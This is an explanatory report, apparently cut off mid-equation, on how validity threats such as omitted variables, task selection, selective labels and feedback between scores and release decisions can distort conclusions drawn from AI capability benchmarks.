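# Internal and external validity threats in AI capability evaluations

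## What an AI evaluation claims and how the claim can fail

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system tasks and use the results to draw a conclusion about its capability or safety. The tasks might be exam questions, faults in software, or simulated customers who want a refund. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems.

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, and firms use them to judge whether it can automate some of their work (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks also serve as indicators of a model's systemic risk under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, and developers of models in the high-risk class face significantly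 more obligations. All of these decisions depend on inferences from a score, and those inferences can be wrong even when the score is calculated correctly.

### One score, followed to a decision

Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own) repairs 60 of the 100 bugs in a benchmark. Strictly, this shows only that 60 of its 100 attempted repairs passed the benchmark's tests on one occasion, in one set-up. People usually want to draw broader conclusions. The developer treats the 60% as a measure of how well the agent repairs bugs, while a software company treats it as a forecast of how much maintenance work the agent could take over. Someone then has to decide whether to let the agent work on live code.

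Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe these inferences as a chain from score to capability, and then from capability to both real-world usefulness and safe, reliable deployment. The inference from score to capability fails if, for example, the agent copied the fix from the project's version history. The inference to usefulness can fail even if the skill is real. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would not merge half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind. A skilled agent may still be unfit to deploy because of the way it fails. A failed repair that leaves a syntax error lowers the score by the same amount as one that deletes a whole branch of the code.

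The inference about safety does not depend on usefulness. An agent that no business would pay for could still do serious damage, so a poor forecast of commercial value is weak evidence about risk.

The agent in this example is a model running inside a harness, which includes the prompts, tools and memory, the limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and the grader that marks the result. Some researchers, including Kirgis and colleagues, call the prompts and tools a "scaffold" and use "harness" only for the machinery that hosts and grades the run. Here, "harness" covers both. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its best performance. They may rewrite the prompt, supply a missing tool or allow several attempts. A model that scores 60% after an afternoon of this might score 75% after a month.

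So the figure of 60% could be an estimate of quite different things. Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity that a study tries to learn. In the example it could be any of these:

- the success rate of this model, in this harness, with a limit of one million tokens per bug, on bugs like these 100;
- the success rate of the same configuration on all the bugs that users reported last year in open-source projects;
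- the highest success rate that anyone could get out of the model with any harness.

The same data might be good evidence about the kind of bug in the benchmark but nearly worthless as evidence about the limit of the model's ability. Carro and colleagues' framework helps evaluators write down an estimand because it lists what they have to specify: the model version, whether the model has had extra training, the mode of access, the settings, the tools, the token budget, the task and the metric.

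### Internal and external validity

The usual vocabulary for such failures comes from research on schools and social programmes. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in 1957 and developed them with Julian Stanley in a 1963 handbook chapter. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley call an experiment internally valid if the treatment really made a difference in that instance. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalises.

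If a class's marks rise after a term with a new textbook, the rise may have happened because the pupils grew older or because they had already sat the test once. Both possibilities are threats to internal validity. Even if the textbook did cause the rise, it may have worked only because the first test alerted pupils to what mattered. The result would then not carry over to schools that give no such test, which is a failure of external validity. Campbell and Stanley listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity. They regarded internal validity as the minimum for interpreting any experiment, and they warned that features that strengthen one kind of validity often weaken the other. Most of their examples came from classrooms, but when they reissued the chapter as a book, Campbell and Stanley (1966) observed that its recommendations applied across the social sciences.

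Campbell and Thomas Cook later divided the two concepts into four, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, gave these their current definitions:

| Type of validity | What the inference concerns |
|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Whether treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly |
| Internal | Whether that covariation reflects a causal effect of the treatment, as the study manipulated or measured it |
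| Construct | Whether the general concepts used to describe the people, settings, treatments and measures fit the particulars |
| External | Whether the causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures |

In this scheme, validity is a property of inferences, never of methods. Random assignment does not guarantee a true conclusion, since participants may drop out of one group faster than the other. Shadish and colleagues open their discussion with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to subtle cues from the researchers about when to start and stop. Hans did tap, and his answers were presumably correct, but the inference that he could do arithmetic was wrong.

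Campbell came to think the term "internal validity" was so easily misunderstood that in 1986 he proposed "local molar causal validity" instead. In that name, which did not catch on, "local" means that the conclusion is confined to the conditions of the study, and "molar" means that the experiment tests a whole package. A patient assigned to psychotherapy, for example, gets the therapist's framed diplomas and furniture as well as the talking. An AI agent is likewise a package of a model and its harness. If one developer's model in its own harness beats another developer's model in a different harness, the result compares the two packages, and crediting the model alone requires a separate argument.

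Machine learning researchers changed the meaning of both terms when they adopted them. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 survey papers, Liao, Taori and colleagues used "internal validity" for problems that arise within a single benchmark and "external validity" for whether progress on one benchmark transfers to other problems. The internal problems they listed were implementation differences, errors in building the test set, overfitting through repeated use of the same test set, and weak baselines. For example, unreported choices in computing BLEU, a common score for machine translation, could shift a result by as much as 1.8 points, when 0.14 points separated the two best systems on one dataset. The review mostly examined whether new algorithms improved on old ones and said little about release decisions. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, published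 in 2022, argued that the relation between a task and the datasets used to represent it had received too little study.

Kirgis and colleagues extend the term further, saying that a benchmark has internal validity if its scores accurately reflect the capability it is meant to measure. Shadish and colleagues had explicitly ruled out this usage, writing that internal validity was never about whether researchers measure what they think they measure.

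The concept of internal validity can reasonably be extended to AI evaluations. "The agent passed because it can repair bugs" is a causal claim, and "the agent passed because it found the answer in the version history" is the kind of rival explanation that Campbell wanted researchers to rule out. A lone score offers no comparison, and Campbell and Stanley held that studies that observe one group once, after the treatment, have almost no scientific value as evidence of cause. A plain description, such as the success rate of one configuration on the benchmark's own tasks, needs no comparison.

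This report uses the terms in a sense that lies between the two traditions. A result has internal validity if it supports the stated conclusion under the tested conditions and other explanations have been ruled out. It has external validity if the conclusion holds for other tasks, users, system configurations and times. The conclusion may be causal or descriptive, but someone has to state it before anyone can assess either kind of validity.

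Construct validity is whether a test measures the concept it names. An evaluator could run a test flawlessly, find the same result on every similar set of problems, and still be wrong to call the result "reasoning". Salaudeen and colleagues consider how far a claim goes beyond what was measured. If a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, claiming that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a fairly small step, because Olympiad problems often call for similar techniques. Claiming that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much larger step. They apply the same approach to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and outscore non-experts on them, which lends some support to a claim about questions of that type. A claim about scientific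 questions in other formats needs tests in those formats, and a claim about general reasoning needs some account of what reasoning is and how it relates to other things we can measure.

A score that doesn't support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one, and Salaudeen and colleagues think critics of benchmarks tend to miss this. Their five types of validity (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential) come from psychometrics, the theory of mental tests, and don't include internal validity. So the AI literature has borrowed terms from two older fields whose vocabularies overlap, which probably explains some of the confusion.

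### How the line between the two can move

Whether a flaw threatens internal or external validity depends on the estimand, the quantity the evaluation claims to measure. Kirgis and colleagues illustrate this with a cyberattack benchmark whose token limit cuts the agent off before it has finished. If the benchmark is supposed to measure the agent's general capacity for such attacks, the limit threatens internal validity, since the agent may have failed only because it ran out of tokens. If the benchmark explicitly measures one configuration, including its token limit, the failure is a correct finding about that configuration. The limit then threatens external validity, because the finding may not hold for an attacker who allows a longer run.

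Token limits matter for this kind of test. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which the performance of cybersecurity agents rose in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens they used, across several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in budget yielded about the same gain as the one before, so within that range there is no obvious budget at which the limit stops mattering.

An evaluator can nearly always restore internal validity by narrowing the claim. "With this budget, this agent completed three attacks out of ten" is hard to dispute. But a regulator deciding about release needs to know what the agent could do with a hundred times the budget. If the evaluator reports only the narrow claim, the regulator must make that inference alone, usually with less information than the evaluator had. It seems better for evaluators to name the quantity the decision depends on and say how far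 their evidence falls short of establishing it.

### Three threats

A correct score can lead to a false conclusion because of unmeasured influences, an unrepresentative choice of tasks, or decisions that influence scores instead of the other way around.

An omitted variable is an unmeasured factor that affects the score and differs between the things compared, so people attribute its effect to something else. For example, people with more education tend to earn more, but Shadish and colleagues point out that intelligence or family background might raise both education and income. The two would then be correlated even if schooling had no effect on pay. Elicitation can be an omitted variable in a comparison of AI models. If one team spent weeks tuning the harness for its own model and an hour on a competitor's, the difference in scores reflects both the models and the tuning effort, and a reader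 who sees only the scores cannot separate them.

Selection bias arises when the tasks, people or models observed differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. An employment scheme in Arkansas deliberately gave its places to the most job-ready applicants, and Shadish and colleagues warn that results from such a group may look better than the scheme would achieve with everyone else. For a benchmark, the corresponding group is the target population of tasks, meaning all the tasks that the conclusion should cover. Its builders draw from a sampling frame, the list of tasks actually available to them. If they take only bugs that come with ready-made automatic tests, and those bugs happen to be tidier than the rest, the score will flatter every agent that takes the benchmark. It may be perfectly accurate for tidy bugs, so the damage is to external validity. (In Campbell's tradition "selection"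 more often means a difference between the groups under comparison, which is a threat to internal validity. The same thing happens in AI evaluation if two models face different tasks.)

Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect influences the supposed cause. Students with low grades often study little, and a parent may conclude that studying too little caused the grades. Shadish and colleagues observe that a low grade is also demoralising and can itself reduce studying, which lowers the next grade. This two-way influence is called feedback. An experimenter can establish the order of events by changing the supposed cause and measuring afterwards, which is often impossible for someone working from old records.

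Scores and decisions about AI systems can influence each other. Scores inform the decision to deploy, and they also steer development. Salaudeen and colleagues note that organisations use benchmark results to allocate resources and direct further training, which can turn into teaching to the test. Decisions can also affect scores, because a developer that has already decided to launch a model has a reason to work harder at eliciting good results from it than from one it means to shelve. If the released models then have higher scores, this could be because scores determined which models were launched or because launch decisions affected the scores.

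## The causal theory of omitted variables, task selection and reverse causation

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no direct effect. The diagrams for omitted variables, task selection and reverse causation are simple enough to describe in words, and they show what an evaluator would need to know to correct each error.

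### Omitted variables

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether programming language affects code quality. In *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, Furia and Torkar (2025) draw an arrow from language to quality, and arrows from the programmer's skill to both. If skilled programmers favour a particular language and nobody has recorded their skill, the researcher will attribute good code to the language when it is due to the programmers' skill.

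In general, let X be the cause of interest, Y the outcome and Z an unmeasured variable that affects Y:

Y = βX + γZ + error

The researcher wants to estimate β, the effect of X, while γ is the effect of Z. The slope of Z on X, δ, is the average change in Z that goes with a one-unit change in X. Z then equals δX plus a constant and a remainder uncorrelated with X. Substituting this into the equation gives X a coefficient of β + γδ, and the estimate from a regression that leaves out Z will tend towards that total. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias of γδ.

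Furia and Torkar illustrate this with simulated data. They set β to 0.40, γ to 0.70 and the link between X and Z to 0.2. The regression without Z put the effect of X at 0.54, as the formula predicts. When they removed the link between X and Z but kept the effect of Z on Y, the same regression recovered 0.40, because omitting Z causes bias only when both links are present. The omission then only added noise, raising the unexplained spread of Y from 1.00 to 1.22.

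Here is an invented example. An analyst finds that new language models score 14 points higher than old ones on a mathematics benchmark. Some developers had trained their models on the test task, meaning on material of the same kind as the test but without the test items, and this adds 20 points to a model's score. It happened to 80% of the new models and 20% of the old ones. X is 1 for a new model and 0 for an old one, so γ is 20, δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the bias is 12 points. Only 2 of the 14 points are left for everything else that changed between the generations. (Researchers have tested for this effect in real models by giving old and new ones the same task training.)

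Whether the 12 points are an error depends on what we want to estimate. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) distinguishes a confounder, which is a common cause of the two variables under study, from a mediator, which lies on the causal path between them. Task training could be a mediator here if developers do more of it now than they used to, so that release date affects task training and task training affects the score. We should then keep the 12 points if we want to know how much better new models do on this benchmark, and remove them if we want to know whether new models would still be better after equal preparation.

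An analyst who has no record of task training can still ask how much an unmeasured factor could matter. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derive a formula for this that also covers relationships more complicated than straight lines:

size of bias = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

The analyst can calculate the scale S. In the simple case, it is the spread of the outcome that the measured variables leave unexplained, divided by the same quantity for the cause. C_Y depends on how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the omitted variable would explain, and C_D on how much of the remaining variation in the cause it would explain. The correlation ρ measures how systematically the two resulting errors vary together. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an example in which the omitted variable fully explains both cause and outcome, but there is no bias because ρ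 is zero.

The formula reproduces the 12 points. Suppose half the models are new and scores within each generation have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of X is 0.5, so S is 10/0.5 = 20. Task training explains 64% of the variation in scores within generations, so C_Y is √0.64 = 0.8. It also explains 36% of the variation in X, so C_D is √(0.36/0.64) = 0.75. The correlation is 1 in absolute value in this simple case, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 20 = 12.

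The analyst knows only the 20, but can ask how strong an omitted variable would have to be to account for the whole 14-point gap. It would have to explain about half of the remaining variation in both the scores and the generation. If the analyst can argue that nothing unmeasured explains more than a tenth of either, the bias is at most about 2 points. This is a sensitivity analysis, and its conclusion is only as reliable as the argument for the one-tenth limit, which can't come from the data. In one common case, where the residuals follow a normal distribution with constant spread, Chernozhukov and colleagues show that one can always construct a hidden variable of any strength short of perfect that fits the observed data exactly.

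### Task selection

In the diagram for task selection, arrows run from a feature of the task, such as whether it has a clear-cut answer, to both the system's success and the task's inclusion in the benchmark. The evaluator sees only the included tasks.

If the evaluator has recorded the feature, reweighting can correct the error. Each task's weight is its type's share of the target population divided by that type's share of the benchmark. In an invented benchmark, 75% of the tasks are short and 25% are long, and an agent succeeds on 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones, so it scores 70%. A firm's own work is 30% short tasks and 70% long ones. The evaluator therefore weights each short task by 0.30/0.75 = 0.4 and each long task by 0.70/0.25 = 2.8, which gives an estimated success rate of 52% for the firm.

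Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it now depends heavily on a quarter of the tasks. A standard measure of this loss is the average squared weight over the benchmark, which is about 2.1 here, so 100 tasks provide roughly as much information as 48 drawn from the firm's own mix.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that every type of task in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the benchmark. Suppose a machine can grade 40% of the tasks in some line of work, and an AI system succeeds on 80% of these tasks but only 30% of the rest. The system's success rate on a benchmark that includes only machine-gradable tasks would be 80%, while its true rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. Reweighting cannot correct this error because the weight for the missing tasks would be 0.6 divided by zero.

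With no data on the missing tasks, the evaluator can only calculate limits on the system's overall success rate, which is 32% if it fails all of them and 92% if it succeeds on all of them. Adding more machine-gradable tasks will never narrow this range, but an assumption about the missing tasks can. If the evaluator assumes that the system does no better on them than on the gradable ones, the upper limit falls to 80%. Grading a small random sample of the missing tasks would narrow the range more. If people graded 50 of them and found a 30% success rate, the overall estimate would be 50%, give or take about 8 points.

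Reweighting assumes that the system does equally well on tasks of the same type in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when an assumption of this kind is justified. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles, estimate its effect at each age and want to know its effect in New York City, where people are older on average. The natural step is to take the effects by age from Los Angeles and average them over New York's ages:

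P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over all ages z

The asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means that experimenters set the treatment to x instead of observing who chose it.

Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is correlated with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers differ in proficiency because they are older, the unadjusted result could be wrong. The researchers can't tell which case holds from the recorded data, because nobody measured age.

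An evaluator of coding agents could make the same mistake. Suppose a firm's bug reports get more comments than a benchmark's, and hard bugs get more comments than easy ones in both. The firm's bugs may be harder, or its staff may comment more on every bug. Reweighting the benchmark by number of comments makes the estimate of an agent's performance at the firm more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

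To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with an extra square pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving out the square for the outcome amounts to assuming that the outcome depends on its causes in the same way in both populations. If squares point to every variable, the populations may have no mechanism in common, and no finding from one carries over to the other. A diagram for an AI benchmark would need a square pointing to the agent's success if, for example, the firm's harness gave the agent fewer tools than the benchmark's did.

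### When the weights leave something out

An omitted variable can undermine reweighting even where the visible features overlap well. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) adapts the formula of Chernozhukov and colleagues to this problem. An evaluator has texts with known answers from a source, such as a benchmark, and texts without answers from a target, and wants to estimate a model's average loss (a measure of error) on the target. The usual estimator combines weights with a second model that predicts the loss from features of the text.

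Both parts depend on a numerical summary of the text, and Lin and colleagues describe two ways for information to go missing. Some of it was never in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Some was in the text, where a human reader would notice it, but the summary lost it. Their bound on the resulting error is

|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

| Term | Meaning | Can the evaluator calculate it? |
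|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting the loss from the recorded features | Yes |
| ν | Square root of the average squared weight: 1 if source and target look alike, larger as overlap gets worse | Yes |
| C_Y | Square root of the share of the unexplained variation in loss that the omitted variables would explain | No |
| C_D | Square root of the proportional rise in the average squared weight if the weights also used the omitted variables | No |
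| ρ | How closely the errors in predicted loss go along with the errors in the weights | No |

(Lin and colleagues define ρ as a squared correlation. The bound agrees with the earlier formula only if ρ is the ordinary correlation.)

An example with invented values shows how far off an estimate could be. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.1. The estimated error rate could then be off by up to 4.4 percentage points if the three unknown terms multiply to 0.1, and by up to 22 points if they multiply to 0.5.

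To calculate any of the three, the evaluator needs the predictions and weights they would have obtained by including the omitted variables. As a rough guide, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some of the available features, seeing how much the results change, and assuming that the unrecorded features matter about as much. This is sensible if the unrecorded features resemble the recorded ones. However, an evaluator who knows each problem's length and topic could hide either one and learn little about the effect of contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in the training data).

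Lin and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The source was the MATH benchmark, which they expected GPT-4.1 to have seen in training. The targets were two altered versions from MATH-Perturb, one that keeps the logic of each problem and one that changes it. The usual estimator overstated GPT-4.1's performance on both targets, and by more when the logic had changed.

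They had the correct answers for the targets, so they could raise the product ρC_YC_D until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's real performance. The product had to be much larger for the problems with changed logic, and its required size also depended on how they summarised the text. Summaries from GPT-4.1 itself left the least unexplained. Most of the simpler methods, including word lists and older language models, put ν² close to 1, as if the altered problems were almost the same as the originals. An evaluator relying on these methods would have seen good overlap and no warning of a problem.

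This experiment shows that omitted differences can be large, but it is weaker evidence that the bound would have helped in advance. The bound widens steadily as the assumed strength rises, so if an estimate is too optimistic, some value will always make the worst case fit. Here that value came from the known answers, which an evaluator making a forecast wouldn't have. Memorisation can also violate the bound's requirement of overlap on the omitted variables as well as the recorded ones. If GPT-4.1 had seen every problem in MATH and none of the altered ones, then "seen in training" has no overlap, and no finite value of C_D would cover it.

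Lin and colleagues also used the bound to train models that should perform better on new data. With Amazon product reviews, they generated the outcome from ten known features and hid a random number of them in each of 100 trials. Training against the worst case beat the usual adjustment by more when the hidden features mattered more. On two real datasets, they had to guess the strength of the hidden features, and tried 11 values for each dataset. Performance improved most at a product of about 0.8 for EmoBank, a set of sentences rated for how positive they sound, and about 0.06 for comments labelled as hate speech or not. It eventually declined above those values. The best values differed by a factor of about 13, so no default would have suited both datasets.

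### Scores and decisions that influence each other

The relation between a measure and an outcome can change because people act on the measure. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a long trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers rush to sell substances that lower cholesterol, and the trial's figures may then no longer describe patients. A benchmark score is also a stand-in for something harder to measure, and developers and regulators act on it.

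Most causal diagrams don't allow loops, so a diagram of feedback needs a date on each variable. For example, one arrow might run from a score in March to a release in April, and another from that release to a score in September. Decisions can distort scores, or the evidence people use to check them, in at least four ways.

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model and publishes the highest score. Suppose also that every variant would average 60 points over many tests, and that single scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 63, or 3 points too high. With two variants the expected excess is 1.1 points, and with a hundred it is 5. Some developers have privately tested many variants before publishing one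 on a leaderboard.

The excess is smaller if the variants differ in true ability. If their true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 4.4 points above average, and half of that lead will reflect higher ability. Retesting the chosen variant on fresh tasks removes the other half on average, provided the developer publishes the retest whatever the result.

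**Deployment plans can affect elicitation effort.** A developer has more reason to tune a model that it plans to launch. In the diagram, arrows run from the release plan to both the release and elicitation, and elicitation raises the score. Released models can therefore have higher scores even if nobody looked at the scores before deciding. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the incentive can reverse because a high score may delay the release. The same plan could then raise a model's commercial scores and lower its scores on dangerous capabilities.

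**Usage data that feed later training.** Once a model is released, the developer learns from users' requests what people want. If the developer trains the next model on such data, the release of the first will raise the score of the second. Some of this improvement may be real, particularly on the kinds of task that users send. But an analyst who compares two developers may attribute the difference in scores to better methods when it is due to a larger customer base. Access to users is then an omitted variable. A benchmark that draws its tasks from real users' requests will favour the established developer further, because its tasks resemble that developer's training data.

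When a high danger rating leads a developer to add safeguards, the more dangerous model can look safer in incident records. In an invented example, model A has a low rating, runs without special safeguards and causes 10 incidents per million conversations. Model B has a high rating and would cause 100 without special safeguards, but the developer responds to the rating by adding safeguards that prevent 95% of them. The records therefore show 10 incidents for A and 5 for B, although the ratings were correct and the developer responded sensibly.

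Doctors use prognostic models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, to decide whom to treat, and treatment makes the outcome less likely. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a systematic review of cardiovascular studies, explains that a model designed to predict risk without treatment will seem to overestimate that risk when tested on treated patients. A new model built from those patients' records will underestimate the untreated risk if it ignores treatment. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* adds that extra treatment in the validation group changes the outcome itself, so it is more than an ordinary difference between groups of patients.

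A prediction model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% risk turn out badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed what happens to patients. By the same reasoning, if danger ratings predicted incidents equally well before and after developers began to act on them, the safeguards probably achieved little. A better way to check the ratings would be to compare them with what happens without safeguards, for example in tests with the safeguards turned off, or to count the attempts that the safeguards blocked.

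### Outcomes that nobody sees

Safeguards change the outcome of releasing a model, and a decision not to release it leaves no outcome to observe. Statisticians call this second problem selective labels, and bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant released before trial may or may not commit another crime, but a judge who detains the defendant never finds out whether they would have. A tool trained to predict reoffending from court records therefore learns only from the people whom judges chose to release.

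*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who calculates a score from a person's characteristics, accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold, and sees the outcome only after acceptance. With dangerous AI models, the rule is reversed: developers release models that score below a limit, and the public sees outcomes only for those models. Suppose developers test 20 models, withhold five because of high danger scores and release 15, one of which causes serious harm. If they had released all 20, the share causing serious harm would have been somewhere between 5% and 30%. The incident records would be the same whether the limit prevented five cases of serious harm or none.

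Reweighting works poorly here because, with a strict threshold, no released models have scores similar to those of the withheld models, so there is no overlap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail on this kind of data even if there are no unobserved variables.

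If some withheld cases do resemble released ones, researchers can predict the missing outcomes from the observed ones, but they need an assumption to do so. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) assumes in effect that cases with the same recorded features have the same average outcome whether or not the decision-maker accepted them. This assumption fails if decision-makers acted on something that isn't in the records, such as an engineer's unease about a model's behaviour. In that case, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) assumes a limit on how far the unseen outcomes can differ from the seen ones and reports a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

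Selection can also create patterns among the released models. Suppose capability and safety are unrelated, and a developer releases any model that is outstanding in either. The less capable released models will then all be very safe, so capability and safety will seem to conflict. Pearl and Bareinboim note that even two independent coin tosses become related once we know that at least one came up tails.

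*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the difficulty arises because the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. A release policy has the same problem. The obvious remedy is to release some models that the policy would have stopped. Lenders can similarly approve a few risky loans, but releasing a model is hard to justify if the potential harm is severe. Release to a small group of users is a compromise, though the developer then learns only about users of that kind.

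### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, and so can make themselves more or less accurate. The distribution of outcomes depends on the prediction rule in use, whereas a static analysis assumes that it is fixed.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of a self-confirming prediction. A model trained on older records gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors then use the model and withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood from anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. When developers retrain the model on the new records, survival among such patients looks even worse.

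Danger ratings that trigger safeguards tend to become inaccurate, because the safeguards reduce the harm that the ratings predicted. Suppose a system would cause 10 incidents a month without safeguards, and the developer adds enough protection to prevent half an incident for each one it forecasts. A forecast of 10 leads to 5 incidents. The developer then lowers its forecast to 5 and relaxes the safeguards, which leads to 7.5 incidents. If it keeps updating its forecast to match the last result, the next results are 6.25 and 6.9, and the series settles at about 6.7. The forecast then matches the results it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. They prove conditions under which repeated retraining reaches this state. In this example, the forecasts settle only if the safeguards added for each forecast incident prevent less than one incident.

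The forecast is accurate at the stable point, but it is still the wrong number for some decisions. A regulator who wants to know whether the safeguards are necessary needs the figure of 10, and can't get it from the monthly records at the stable point. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes a related distinction between improving a forecast's accuracy by learning more about the world and improving it by steering the world towards the forecast. If the developer who makes the forecasts also controls the safeguards, a good record of predicting incidents could come from either.

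### How much is gained by stating the assumptions

All these corrections assume either a causal diagram or a limit on how large an effect an unmeasured factor could have. Leeb and colleagues think evaluators should state such assumptions openly. They describe a chatbot that makes several arithmetic mistakes on a word problem about money and time but still gets the right answer because the mistakes cancel out. Marking the answer correct doesn't test the causal claim that sound reasoning produced it.

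Leeb and colleagues also discuss a finding by other researchers that language models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training data. An evaluator who never looked at the training data would see only that models get some numbers wrong more often, and might conclude that those numbers are intrinsically difficult, although the rules of multiplication are the same for all numbers. Drawing a diagram would at least prompt the evaluator to ask what else might explain the pattern. Leeb and colleagues add that the correlation doesn't establish that frequency causes accuracy either, since both could have a common cause.

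*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) similarly argues for stating a theory of capability. It argues that the ordinary average score already assumes one, because it treats each observed result as the true ability on that item plus random error that averages to zero. But AI systems also respond to phrasing, settings and context in systematic ways. A benchmark usually has one phrasing of each question, often from the same few writers, so the effect of phrasing may not average out. Unless we assume that it does, we cannot separate ability from sensitivity to wording, however many results we score.

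Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the answers of seven open models. Simple averages and item response theory, which accounts for each question's difficulty, mostly ranked the models in the same order. Estimates of particular skills were less stable. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge to the assumed structure as a separate skill, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly even though their answers hadn't changed, because some of their mistakes could now be attributed to a lack of world knowledge.

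That result also supports the main objection, that such assumptions are untestable. If two plausible structures can lead to different conclusions and the data can't distinguish between them, a formal theory may only make a guess look rigorous. Causal researchers concede much of this. Pearl and Bareinboim's two accounts of language proficiency fit the same records, and Leeb and colleagues accept that the data often leave the diagram severely underdetermined. They answer that an imperfect model can still be useful, and that researchers can revise it as evidence comes in.

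The objection is strongest against precise numbers that rest on a guess about an unmeasured variable. It is a much weaker reason to say nothing, because an evaluator who reports a plain average still assumes something about phrasing and the omitted tasks. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because an explicit assumption invites criticism, but that criticism is useful to a reader who has to act on the score.

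Many of the assumptions also can't be tested with the existing data but could be tested with new data. An evaluator can rephrase the questions, give every model the same task training, or pay people to grade a sample of the tasks that machines can't grade. It is harder to find out what would have happened if a developer had released a model it withheld, and an evaluator may only be able to honestly report a range, such as 5% to 30%.

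How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on how the score will be used. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, which need only be quick and roughly related to later performance. A developer comparing two versions of its own model on the same questions can often accept such a benchmark, since many of the distortions will affect both versions about equally. The distortions are less likely to cancel in comparisons between developers, or between a test and real use.

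## Controlled experiments that change one condition of a test

An evaluator who suspects that an unmeasured factor is affecting a score can change that factor and rerun the test with the same model and tasks. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the factor affects it. This method suits AI models unusually well because evaluators can start a model from the same state for every run, whereas a pupil's first attempt at a test affects the second.

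### Giving old and new models the same preparation

The invented example, in which new models beat old ones because they were trained on the test task, has a real counterpart. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or chat. The largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the newest came out in 2024, so the figures come from an earlier generation than the models in use now.

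Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after. Around that time, developers began to mention in their technical reports that they added instructions to pretraining, the long first stage of training, or chose the pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. Both practices are forms of training on the test task, which the researchers don't regard as cheating.

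Models with more training compute generally score higher, so a fair comparison has to allow for compute. They fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

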